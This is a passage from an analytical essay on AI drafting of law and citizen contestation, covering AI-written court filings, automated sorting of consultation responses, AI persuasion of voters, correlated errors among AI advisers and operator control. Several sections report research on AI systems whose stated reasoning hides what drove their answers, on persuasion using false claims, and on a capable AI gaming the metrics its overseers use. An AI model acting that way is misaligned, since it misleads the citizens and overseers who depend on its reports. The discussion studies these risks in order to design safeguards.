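State courts hear most American cases, and AI seems to be common there too. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar figure for San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases. Law360's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts* puts the Santa Clara estimate at 72% of complaints from people without lawyers and 34% of those from attorneys.

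These estimates depend heavily on the detector. In the Stanford research, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on filings in which judges had found invented citations, since they could be confident these involved AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises Shah and Levy for relying on a detector whose benchmark did not include legal text, and warns that such tools often flag writing by people who learned English as a second language. However, Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026, so false alarms can't explain most of the rise.

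### Invented cases

A chatbot may cite court decisions that don't exist. The researcher Damien Charlotin has documented hundreds of AI errors by litigants, lawyers and judges, including nearly 90 cases in California since August 2024, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). One Los Angeles lawyer was fined $10,000 for citing invented cases. Lawyers can check every citation in databases they already pay for, but people without lawyers may not know they need to. A judge who finds one invented case may stop trusting the rest of the claim, even if it is sound.

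Planning objections have the same problem. Objector, a British service launched in 2025, charges about £45 to find grounds for objecting to a neighbour's planning application and draft a letter. Its founders say they built it after struggling with the planning system. But one planning lawyer told the *Guardian* that his firm had seen AI-written objections citing earlier decisions that didn't exist. No study seems to show whether objections written with AI succeed more often than others.

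The evidence on insurance appeals has a similar gap. Claimable, an American company that drafts appeals with AI, has reported that about 80% of its customers win, but Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors succeed about as often overall when they appeal. Claimable also chooses which kinds of refusal to take on, so only a comparison with similar patients who wrote their own appeals would show how much the tool adds.

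### A flood of challenges

Arbel (2025) argues in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that AI may give more people access to justice while making courts worse at delivering it. If everyone with a good claim could file it for almost nothing, courts would receive far more claims than they could hear. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per federal court than before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy found no change in how quickly these cases ended, so the courts seem to have coped so far. But only Congress can add federal judgeships, and the extra work may mean that judges give each case less attention, which the records don't measure.

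In the model regime, a company that wanted to delay a measure could also flood the review bodies with thousands of slightly different objections, and people with genuine complaints would wait in the same queue. If the operator then raised fees or shortened deadlines to protect the review bodies, the traders and tenants would drop out before the company did.

Public comments were easy to fake before chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, mostly by using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million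 comments against repeal under invented names.

Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, later isolated about 800,000 comments that were not form letters or duplicates, and found that 99.7% of them opposed the repeal. The commission went ahead anyway, saying it weighed arguments instead of counting comments, so the fakes probably did not change the decision. But they made the docket almost useless as evidence of what people wanted, which hurt the side with more genuine supporters.

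Singel could filter out the copies because they looked alike, but AI can word each comment differently. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poorer Americans. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and in his tests people could not tell them from real ones. He then told the officials what he had done, and they removed his comments.

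In 2025, air-quality regulators in southern California received more than 20,000 emails opposing a plan to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the emails came through CiviClick, a platform that advertises AI-assisted campaigns. The agency's staff contacted a small sample of the senders, and at least three said they had never written to the agency. The board rejected the plan, though its members may have had other reasons. Most of the senders may well have been real people who agreed with the message, but it is unclear how to classify an email that someone approves after reading one line of it.

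### Sorting the responses

Governments have started using AI to analyse consultation responses. The British government built Consult, which finds the main themes in the answers to each question and records which themes each response mentions. In May 2025 the government announced the tool's first live use, on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as fillers. Later that year, Consult took two hours to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, according to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

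The government expects large savings. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an official page about the Consult tool, puts the cost of manual analysis at up to £100,000 per consultation and says initial testing suggested Consult would be 400 times cheaper. That would reduce £100,000 to £250. The government runs about 500 consultations a year and estimates that analysing them takes 75,000 working days and costs £20 million, an average of £40,000 each.

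These figures make sense only if people do little of the checking. In the Scottish trial, officials took a median of 23 seconds to review the tool's work on a response, according to Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*. At that pace, reviewing 50,000 responses would take one person about 320 hours, or more than eight working weeks. That is much faster than analysing them by hand, but far longer than two hours.

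*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), the official evaluation of the Scottish trial, concluded that the tool generally matched responses to themes well. The tool's F1 score was 0.76, where 1 would mean full agreement with the human reviewers. If it assigned wrong themes as often as it missed right ones, about a quarter of the themes it assigned would be wrong and it would miss about a quarter of the right ones. These errors hardly changed the ranking of themes, and human analysts also disagree with one another.

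But a ranking is a poor test of whether a tool can recognise a good objection. If 2,000 people responded to a plan to ban cosmetic procedures for under-18s, one nurse might point out that the wording would also stop a clinic from treating a teenager's burn scars. If the tool filed her response under "supports age limits", the ranking would stay the same, but officials would miss the one comment that should have changed the text. Pettit wants challenges to succeed by argument and not by numbers, so for his purposes an evaluation should measure how often the tool finds rare objections, which reviewers could do by planting some among the responses.

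### Does a machine's reading count as a hearing?

Courts faced a version of this question when officials began to rely on their staff. The US Supreme Court held in 1936 that "the one who decides must hear", but allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence first. English courts require officials to take consultation responses conscientiously into account, which also allows them to have help. On this approach, Consult is acceptable if the official who makes the decision then considers the objections it finds.

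A defender of AI sorting could go further and argue that the system processes the last response as thoroughly as the first, whereas a contractor coding her four-hundredth form of the day may barely take it in. On this argument, if a good objection is more likely to change the policy when a machine reads it, people have more control than before, even though the reader isn't human.

This is a good argument for using a machine to read objections, but a hearing also requires someone who can change the decision to face the objection and answer it. An operator who sees only a chart showing that 4% of responses mentioned "accessibility" never has to tell a blind man why the new ticket machines have no speech. Cohen-Sasson notes that being heard can matter to people even when they lose, and few would feel heard by a system that nobody in charge had consulted. The choice of sorter also matters, because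 if the model regime's drafter summarised the objections to its own proposals, one error, such as a failure to consider people without smartphones, could affect both the measure and the summary of complaints about it.

Courts are starting to use AI too. Los Angeles County's main trial court is testing a tool from the company Learned Hand that writes research memos and draft orders for judges, under a contract worth about $314,000. CalMatters reports that people can't tell whether the tool has been used on their case, and that the company says it tests for accuracy and bias but hasn't published results. A tenant might use AI to write her complaint and receive an order drafted by a different AI system. The judge still decides, but the tenant would have no way of knowing if the memo left out her best point.

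People who object could at least see how the system classified their response and correct it. Officials could also read a random sample of responses in full, as well as every response that fits none of the themes. Even if this takes a few weeks, the consultation will still be far cheaper than before.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

Identity checks would have stopped the student who invented 7.7 million commenters. They would have worked less well against the broadband campaign, which used real names and addresses, unless each person had to confirm the comment through a secure login. Even then, someone can log in and submit a comment that a lobby group's AI wrote. Checks also deter people with reason to be afraid, such as a migrant without papers or an employee who knows her company is breaking the rules. An independent body could verify identities and hide them from the operator, but people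 would have to trust it.

Limiting everyone to one response makes sense when the number of people matters, as in a petition. It makes less sense for arguments, since an engineer may find five separate faults in a plan and a good point doesn't get better when 10,000 people repeat it. It seems best to let anyone submit arguments, anonymously if necessary, without counting them, and to require a verified identity for petitions and vetoes, where the count decides the result. Verification has limits, though. Swiss municipalities check signatures against the electoral register, but this shows only that a voter exists, not that she signed. In 2024 the federal authorities were pursuing commercial collectors suspected of forging signatures.

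A public advocate could do more about Galanter's problem by acting as a repeat player on behalf of one-shotters. Many American states have an office that represents households when electricity companies ask to raise prices. It employs its own experts, appears in case after case and can refuse a settlement that would hurt future customers. An advocate in the model regime could also use AI to search for people who lost out under a measure but never complained. But the government usually funds the office and can cut its budget after an embarrassing defeat. An advocate also has to choose between clients, since a lower tariff for pensioners may mean a higher one for families.

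Another way is to pay challengers directly. California requires utilities to pay the costs of groups that make a "substantial contribution" to a decision by the state's utilities regulator, and customers fund this through their bills. This rewards useful arguments and not just the number of objections. But the money comes afterwards, so a group needs savings or a loan to take part. Groups that already know the procedure are also more likely to qualify. Paying in advance would help newcomers but would also fund some hopeless cases.

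Reviewing decisions automatically may work better for people who never object. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, so the patient doesn't have to appeal twice. AI can make such reviews faster and more accurate. In tests by Worledge and colleagues, an assistant that pointed reviewers to the relevant passages cut their errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34% on checks that required a long search through documents. Automatic review helps even a debtor who never opens the letter, whereas she would have to open it and know what to ask before a chatbot could help. But it finds only the faults that reviewers have been told to look for.

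Randomly chosen citizen panels could consider objections that nobody has the money to pursue. A panel might read a sample of responses, question the operator and send a measure back. It can't be hired or flooded, and its members need no experience. However, most people invited to join such a panel decline, and those who accept tend to be more educated and more interested in politics, so organisers have to correct for the imbalance.

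Small groups also often go unrepresented by chance. If 2% of a city's residents live in basement flats, a panel of 12 has a 78% chance of containing none of them, and even a panel of 100 has a 13% chance. A panel without any of them would learn about the flooding only if a tenant or an advocate reported it.

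## Can people contest a drafter that reasons better than they do?

A public advocate can report that basements flood. But if the drafter replies that pumps would push the water into the next street, somebody has to check whether that is true. Today a challenger with enough money can usually hire an engineer who knows as much as the government's engineers. If the drafter is a very capable AI, there might be no expert who knows enough to check its claim.

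### Cognitive comparability

Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly equal mental abilities, which the paper calls cognitive comparability. John Rawls required that citizens be able to follow the justifications for how the state uses its power. Pettit's contestation requires them to recognise arbitrary interference. Joseph Raz required less. He considered an authority legitimate if obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have, so they need not understand its reasoning, but they must still be able to judge its record.

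People might be unable to follow a decision for two reasons. The first is opacity, where they can't see the reasoning but could follow it if they did. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, although its developer kept the workings secret. The program was a simple statistical model, so disclosure would have solved most of the problem. The second reason is incomprehensibility, where people could see every step and still not follow the reasoning because it is beyond any human mind. Rost thinks better tools for inspecting AI may fix opacity but sees no such fix for incomprehensibility.

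Rost also claims that checks which normally work independently would begin to fail together if a ruler were far more capable than its overseers. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but its governor still has to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can refuse to reappoint him. With a far more capable ruler, explanation, questioning and sanctions would all weaken, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the ruler's performance for themselves. On this argument, a court, an ombudsman and a citizen panel together might give little more protection than one of them alone.

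The paper is a preprint, and its author runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI. It also considers a much more extreme case than the model regime, a superintelligent authority that far exceeds every human institution and has binding power over some limited field, such as checking compliance with treaties. Existing AI drafters write text that takes effect only if humans adopt it, and even the model regime's drafter can't overrule a court. People also have to understand a law well enough to obey it, so the measure can't be incomprehensible, although the argument for it might be.

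Rost considers the objection that this result follows from the definition, since a ruler beyond human judgement must fail tests that require human judgement. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests aren't designed to make every institution fail, but the verdict on the extreme case still follows largely from how Rost defines it. Whether people can contest a less extreme drafter depends largely on what they object to.

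### Judging experts without matching them

Few citizens could run a central bank's forecasting model, but anyone can compare inflation with the bank's target. People can also judge medical regulators without being able to analyse a drug trial, because they can understand complaints about how a drug was approved. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of the eleven outside advisers who voted had accepted the main trial as primary evidence that it worked. Three members of the advisory committee resigned. A congressional investigation later found that the agency had failed to document many of its contacts with the manufacturer.

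But the complaints were persuasive largely because independent experts had examined the same data and disagreed with the agency. If a drafter were better than every human expert, its critics would have no such experts to cite, or the experts' disagreement might only show that the experts were wrong.

| Objection | Invented example | What the challenger has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A new bus timetable stops a nurse getting to her night shift | Her own situation |
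| Breach of a right | A rule lets inspectors enter homes without a warrant | The right and the text of the rule |
| Missed promise | The operator promised four-week waits for a clinic, and people wait nine | The promise and the figures |
| Conflict of interest | The operator owns shares in the firm that makes a compulsory water meter | Who gains |
| Faulty procedure | The consultation closed before the data came out | The rules and the dates |
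| Wrong cause | Rents rose after a new rent rule, and the operator blames migration | What would have happened without the rule |
| Wrong forecast | The drafter's flood model understates the risk | How the model works, or a better one |
| Better alternative | Another tax would raise as much and hurt fewer people | The effects of a tax nobody has tried |

Only objections about causes, forecasts and alternatives require someone who can match the drafter's analysis. Ordinary people can raise other objections, but they may need that analysis to defend some of them. The nurse can prove that the timetable harms her, but the operator can reply that it helps a thousand other passengers more. To answer, she would need the drafter's passenger forecasts. A right would be more useful to her because it can defeat a measure whatever the total benefits are.

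Promises have a different weakness. Rost points out that a very capable ruler could anticipate and shape the measures by which people judge it. If the operator promises shorter waiting lists, the easiest way for the drafter to deliver them may be to make it harder to join the list. An independent body, rather than the operator, could choose the test and count the people who gave up trying to join.

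Harm and unmet promises also appear only after a measure takes effect. That is tolerable for a bus timetable, which the city can change back, but not for a dam, so people need expert help most with decisions they can't reverse.

Citizens may not need help from a system as capable as the drafter, because checking can take less ability than producing. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested AI systems on 1,000 graded attempts at olympiad problems. When it combined several ways of asking GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download, to check a proof, the model missed 14% of the errors, compared with 5% for the stronger GPT-5.2. It also rejected some sound proofs. A weaker checker is therefore useful, though less reliable. But policies can't be judged valid or invalid the way proofs can, because people who agree on all the facts about a housing policy can still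 disagree about whether it is good.

### When the drafter explains its own draft

Voters deciding whether to veto a measure will want someone to explain it, and the drafter is an obvious choice. It may also be very good at changing their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) reports an experiment in which people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, done paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person,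 depending on the group of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accuracy mattered much less, since false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

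The participants were paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, longer than many voters would spend on a measure about parking. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. But the operator needs it to last only until the vote. A change in average agreement isn't the same as a change in vote share, but even a small effect could decide a close vote. The Swiss law on electronic identity passed with 50.4%.

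Persuasion also increases the agenda-setter's power in Romer and Rosenthal's model. In the bus example, funding was 20 and the median voter wanted 50, so a drafter with a target of 90 could get only 80. Each point the drafter adds to the voter's ideal raises that limit by two points. If its explanation moves her ideal to 55, the limit rises to 2 × 55 − 20 = 90, and the drafter can reach its target.

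Pettit counts misrepresentation as a form of interference, so an operator whose drafter lies to voters interferes with their choice. The wrong is harder to identify if the drafter tells them only true things that favour the measure. Writing about advertising and social media, Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that companies dominate people when they can shape people's beliefs at their own discretion and nobody can hold them to account. By that standard, an operator with such power would dominate voters even if its explanations happened to be fair.

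An AI that selects the facts that suit it in a private conversation comes closer to domination than a politician who does the same in a campaign speech, because the politician's rivals hear the speech and answer it, while nobody answers the dozens of claims the AI makes. Giving opponents an equally persuasive system would help, though Hackenburg and colleagues note that whoever builds the systems can decide which positions they will argue for.

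A simpler precaution is to limit the operator to giving everyone the same short explanation, which opponents can answer point by point. This would remove much of the advantage of volume. But voters could no longer ask the drafter about their own case, and an accurate system could inform them better than a leaflet would. An independent body could run a separate system to answer questions, and publish the answers with names removed so critics could correct them.

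### A second AI as adviser

Citizens and judges could also use AI to examine the drafter's work. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions but could help people find information and hold their leaders to account. A tenant might use AI to find the one clause in a 400-page measure that affects them, and a judge might use it to identify which assumption in a flood model matters most.

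Current models can be poor advisers on law, at least without access to the statutes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 models that could not search the web. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half the legal rules they cited were right. Answers that seemed relevant to the question were often wrong, so a tenant couldn't judge the advice by how relevant it seemed to her problem.

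Better access to legal texts would probably fix many of these mistakes. But an adviser that is accurate in general can still miss the drafter's errors. Suppose the drafter leaves 50 faults in a year's measures, and an adviser generally overlooks 10% of faults. If the adviser's oversights are unrelated to the drafter's, five faults will remain. If the two tend to miss the same faults, so that the adviser overlooks 60% of those the drafter left, 30 will remain.

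Most of the evidence suggests that different models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

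Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much correlated errors reduce the evidence from a panel of AI judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they provided about as much evidence as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. A citizen who consulted all three and found that they agreed would have learned little more than by asking one.

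Policy depends heavily on forecasts, where the overlap may be even larger. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that a Claude and a Gemini model had almost unrelated errors across 62 tasks, although most of the other models it tested were very alike. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), choosing a checker from another model family did not reduce shared errors. The largest gains came from pairing a model that hesitated to reach a verdict with one that readily did so, though the study compared only a few combinations. Which company made a model is therefore a poor guide to whether its errors will be independent of another model's. A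 review body could instead keep a record of faults found in past measures and choose the adviser that detects the most of them.

It would still have to balance independence against accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones, they roughly doubled the amount of independent evidence. But on the same questions, a majority vote of that mixed panel was right slightly less often than a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

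Shared errors could make Rost's second claim true even without superintelligence. If the court, the ombudsman and the challenger all consult systems that overlook what the drafter overlooked, none of them will catch the fault. Rost mentions having several AI systems check one another as a possible remedy, but this would work only if the systems made different errors. The nurse who can't get to work may be a better safeguard here, because she can notice the fault without analysing the policy.

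### Do the stated reasons explain the decision?

Citizens who challenge a measure by argument attack its published reasons, which may not be what led the drafter to propose it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a suggested answer, and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's choice. The hint usually appeared in the working some models produced before answering, but others often left it out. It appeared much less often in the answers themselves. The exact rates depend a good deal on what researchers count as a mention, but a review body would learn more from the working than from the published reasons alone.

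Even a model's written reasoning can mislead a careful reader. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) studied how small models solve mathematical problems. They restarted a model many times from just before and just after each step, and compared how often it reached the same answer. In one solution, two sentences looked equally important because both suggested checking for a mistake. One made no difference, while the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other AI systems that read the text could only partly identify the steps that mattered.

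Reviewers can test the reasons a drafter gives. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing the facts a model called decisive and seeing whether its answer changes accordingly. If the drafter says it put a clinic on Mill Road because of the bus stop there, a review body could move the bus stop in the data and run the drafter again. If the clinic stays on Mill Road, the bus stop probably wasn't decisive. This tests only the drafter, not its operator, who might have asked for ten drafts and picked the one that favored the operator's friends.

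How a drafter reached its decision matters much less if the published reasons are true and show that the measure is better than the alternatives. A proof is valid however its author found it, and human judges may decide by instinct and look for the grounds afterwards. But often the published reasons would support several options equally well, as with the three prison sites, so some unstated factor determined the choice. Someone who lives beside the chosen site has good reason to want to know what it was.

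### Requiring reasons that people can check

Suppose no measure could take effect unless citizens could check the reasons for it. Requiring every citizen to be able to do this would rule out most vaccine schedules and interest-rate decisions. A more workable rule would require that independent specialists be able to test each step of the argument using published data, and that other citizens be able to question the specialists. The specialists could use AI, but another model's agreement wouldn't count as a reason.

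Rost argues that a superintelligent ruler would lose its advantage if it had to reason only in ways humans can follow. But much of a drafter's advantage may lie in finding things that people can easily confirm afterwards. For example, any tax lawyer could see the loophole in Estonia's gambling tax once an AI checker had pointed it out.

The rule also allows measures that work for unknown reasons. Suppose the drafter finds a pattern in health records and proposes screening some people for cancer at 43 instead of 50, but no doctor can understand why it chose that age. The health service could run a trial. If fewer people died in the group screened earlier, citizens would have a reason they could check. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked. Rost similarly suggests limiting an AI authority to fields where people can judge the outcomes. A trial takes years,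 though, and some people would die during it who would have lived if the health service had trusted the drafter.

The rule would exclude measures that people can neither follow nor try out. These might include banking rules meant to prevent a crisis that happens once in 50 years, or a plan of 200 changes to taxes and benefits that works only as a whole. Some would be good policy, and excluding them could mean large losses. Suppose the rule excludes 15 measures in 100, of which 14 would each bring a gain of 1 and one would cause a loss of 5. The rule then leaves society worse off by 9. If the bad measure would instead cause a loss of 50, the rule leaves society better off by 36.

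Nobody could be confident which of these cases applied, because people can't assess the measures in question. The drafter's record on other measures is some evidence, but people can't infer much from its success with bus timetables about how well it can prevent a banking crisis. The case for the rule is therefore strongest where a mistake could be very large and hard to reverse.

The rule would also give the operator a reason to have the drafter write simple, checkable justifications for measures it chose on other grounds. Reviewers would have to check whether the stated reasons were true and whether they favoured this measure over the obvious alternatives. That second check brings back the kind of comparison that challengers most need expertise to make, although they would at least have the data.

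As a compromise, the government could adopt a measure that citizens cannot check, but only for a limited time and only if it could undo the measure. The combined tax plan might qualify, provided that the old system remained ready to use and the government could compensate people if the plan failed. A dam would not qualify because the government could not easily undo it.

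## Which version of the regime leaves citizens undominated?

How much power citizens have in the model regime depends on what they can do besides vote no. Three versions of the regime cover most of the possibilities.

In the veto-only version, the drafter's measures take effect unless enough citizens demand a vote and a majority then rejects them. The review version adds independent bodies that hear reasoned challenges, can suspend a measure while they examine it, and can put citizens' amendments on the ballot. In the elected version, citizens keep all those powers, and elected representatives set the goals that rival drafters compete to meet. Citizens can also commission drafts and vote to replace a drafter.

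### A road charge in three versions

Suppose a city's roads are jammed and the drafter proposes charging cars £8 a day to enter the centre. Rosa cleans offices and drives in at 5 a.m., before the buses start. Martin commutes from a suburb just outside the city boundary. Hana lives on a busy road, and her son has asthma.

| | Veto-only | Review | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Vote against the whole charge | Propose an exemption for trips before 6 a.m. | Commission a plan for an early bus |
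| Martin | Nothing, unless suburbs can vote | Argue that the charge unlawfully discriminates against outsiders | Little more, unless his suburb helps elect the representatives |
| Hana | Vote to keep the charge if others challenge it | Propose extending the zone to her road | Press candidates to make clean air a goal before anyone drafts a charge |

If Rosa has only a veto, she has to oppose a charge she may mostly agree with. The result may also depend on the timing of the vote. Stockholm ran its charge as a seven-month trial in 2006. Just before the trial, only 34% of people said they would probably or most likely vote to make it permanent, according to TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*. Traffic into and out of the zone then fell by 22%, and 53% backed the charge in September's referendum. Edinburgh voted before its charge took effect, and a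 clear majority rejected it, according to *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, by the campaign group T&E. Edinburgh might have rejected it after a trial too. But an early vote in Stockholm would probably have blocked a charge that more than two-thirds of the population later supported, according to Eliasson's *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014).

Who can vote also matters. The city of Stockholm voted to keep the charge, but most votes cast across the county were against it. *The Stockholm congestion charges – five years on* notes that this total overstates the county's opposition, since only about half of the neighbouring municipalities held a vote. Even so, an operator who could choose both the date and the electorate would have a good chance of getting the result they wanted.

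New York's $9 toll for driving into central Manhattan shows what reasoned review can add. The toll began in January 2025, and the federal transport department withdrew its approval the following month. In March 2026 a judge ruled the withdrawal arbitrary and capricious, according to Associated Press' *New York’s congestion toll into Manhattan upheld by a federal judge* (2026). The same judge had earlier dismissed lawsuits against the toll from opponents including New Jersey's governor, a truckers' group and suburban leaders. In July an appeals court rejected two suburban counties' claims that the toll was discriminatory and restricted the right to travel, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*. The federal effort to end the toll was still before that court in September.

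Review therefore stopped officials from ending the toll without justifying it, but gave people in Martin's position only a hearing. Rosa would do better with an amendment than with a lawsuit, because she wouldn't have to prove that charging her was illegal.

The power to suspend a measure could do harm in the case of New York's congestion toll. The agency that runs the toll says it kept some 27 million vehicles out of central Manhattan in its first year and made drivers' commutes 23% faster. The toll also raised $500 million for trains and buses that year, according to Uebelacker (2026), in *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*. If it had been suspended for that year, the city would have lost these benefits and voters would have learned nothing about how the toll worked. Since a city can refund a road charge, a review body could reasonably let the toll run during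 a challenge and save suspension for harm that money can't repair.

Hana can influence policy before a draft exists only in the elected version. But elections are a messy way to set goals. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused the toll in 2024, which many people saw as an attempt to help suburban Democrats in congressional races. After the election she revived it at $9 instead of $15. In Stockholm, the Social Democratic mayor had promised not to introduce a charge. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* describes how the small Green party forced the trial through anyway, in exchange for supporting a Social Democratic national government. Voters later kept the charge, but elected politicians had introduced it only by breaking a promise to them.

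### Scoring the versions

The next table shows how each version scores against the ten requirements for popular control set out earlier, assuming that challenges are affordable and the review bodies are honest.

| Requirement | Veto-only | Review | Elected | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | Poor | Fair | Fair | One person can start a review but not a referendum |
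| Independence | Poor | Fair | Good | Voters can remove an operator who tampers with challenges |
| Effect | Fair | Good | Good | Reviewers can stop a vetoed measure returning under another name |
| Acceptable direction | Poor | Fair | Good | Only elected goals decide which subjects come up |
| Basis | Poor | Good | Fair | Reviewers test reasons, but politicians trade favours |
| Voice | Fair | Good | Good | A single objector can get an answer |
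| Forum | Poor | Good | Good | A veto involves no hearing |
| Protected liberties | Poor | Good | Good | Courts can overrule a majority |
| Capacity to act together | Fair | Fair | Good | Parties keep people organised between disputes |
| Tough luck | Poor | Fair | Good | Losers have a share in choosing the goals |

Several of these scores are open to dispute. The elected version scores lower than the review version on basis because bargains like Stockholm's leave challengers with no reasoning to contest. Someone who cares only whether the published reasons are sound would score the two versions equally.

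The elected version may also deserve lower marks for access and independence. The conference paper *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* argues that even Pettit's own institutions don't give citizens equal and unconditioned influence. It would rule out certain electoral systems and lower the social and economic barriers to becoming a legislator. It also raises concerns about the power elected legislators have over everybody else.

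The most important dispute is over acceptable direction. The review version scores only "fair" because the operator still chooses which problems the drafter works on. A defender might say that leaving out a subject, such as the pumps the tenants wanted, doesn't count as interference. If so, the review version comes close to the elected one.

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because independence matters more than the other rows, but the veto-only version fails on almost any reading. The review version protects people against particular measures but gives them no control over whoever decides the measures' aims. The elected version has the best claim to leave citizens undominated, because it gives them back a share in the authorship of policy.

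### The operator problem

Suppose the operator has told the drafter to value travellers' time by their wages. A lawyer's hour in traffic then counts for more than Rosa's. This year the drafter proposes the road charge, which speeds up driving for those who can afford it, and next year it proposes cutting slow bus routes. Citizens may veto the bus cuts, but the instruction stays in place and affects every later transport measure. They might never discover the instruction, because each measure would come with its own respectable reasons.

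A veto over texts does not limit this power. The operator may also be more than one body. A city office might write the instructions while a company trains the model, and the company could change the city's future policy by releasing an update, without anyone at city hall deciding to change it.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose argument Hamilton discusses, think rule by algorithm could nevertheless reduce domination, because algorithms have no will of their own and can replace officials' discretion, along with the biases that come from hunger, mood and pride. They add that the algorithm must not "simply transmit the will of its creators", that the people's representatives must implement it, and that citizens must be able to contest it. The review version meets only the last condition. An operator that weights people's time by their wages is transmitting its will through the drafter,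 even if the drafter calculates impartially.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as centres of power in their own right, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and calls for checks and balances among all four. Its claim is about what the systems do in society, so it doesn't depend on their being conscious. If a drafter kept leaning in a direction nobody had chosen, controlling the operator would not be enough. But somebody can still retrain or switch off a city's drafter, so controlling the operator seems the right place to start.

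### Citizens as editors of the operator

The most detailed proposal for citizen control over an operator concerns social media. In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac proposes giving each large platform a board of 51 citizens chosen by lot. Members would serve for three years, and a third of the seats would turn over each year so that newcomers could learn from longer-serving members instead of depending on experts. The board could freeze an algorithm, veto a new one, or commission a replacement and oblige the company to help build it. It would have to justify its decisions at public hearings.

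Most board members couldn't read the code, so Aytac proposes having rival experts challenge each other's claims in front of the board and letting members judge a commissioned algorithm by its observable effects. Courts could check whether a decision concerned democratic communication and whether it violated free speech or discrimination law, but not whether it was wise.

A similar board could inspect the drafter's instructions, notice the rule about wages and freeze it. This would address the cause of the biased measures, whereas a veto could only remove the measures one at a time. The board would need to work inside the operator's organisation, as Aytac recommends for platforms, because outsiders tend to learn about a change only after it has taken effect.

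Two parts of the proposal don't suit a drafter. Aytac gives each board a single issue so that the work doesn't overwhelm its members, but a drafter writes about everything from parking to hospitals. A board might cope if it dealt only with the standing instructions, or if each field of policy had its own board. The harder problem is legitimacy. When critics object that nobody elected the boards, Aytac replies that they take power from private companies that nobody elected either. This reply would not work for a board that controlled a drafter of public law, because that board would hold power that normally belongs to elected representatives.

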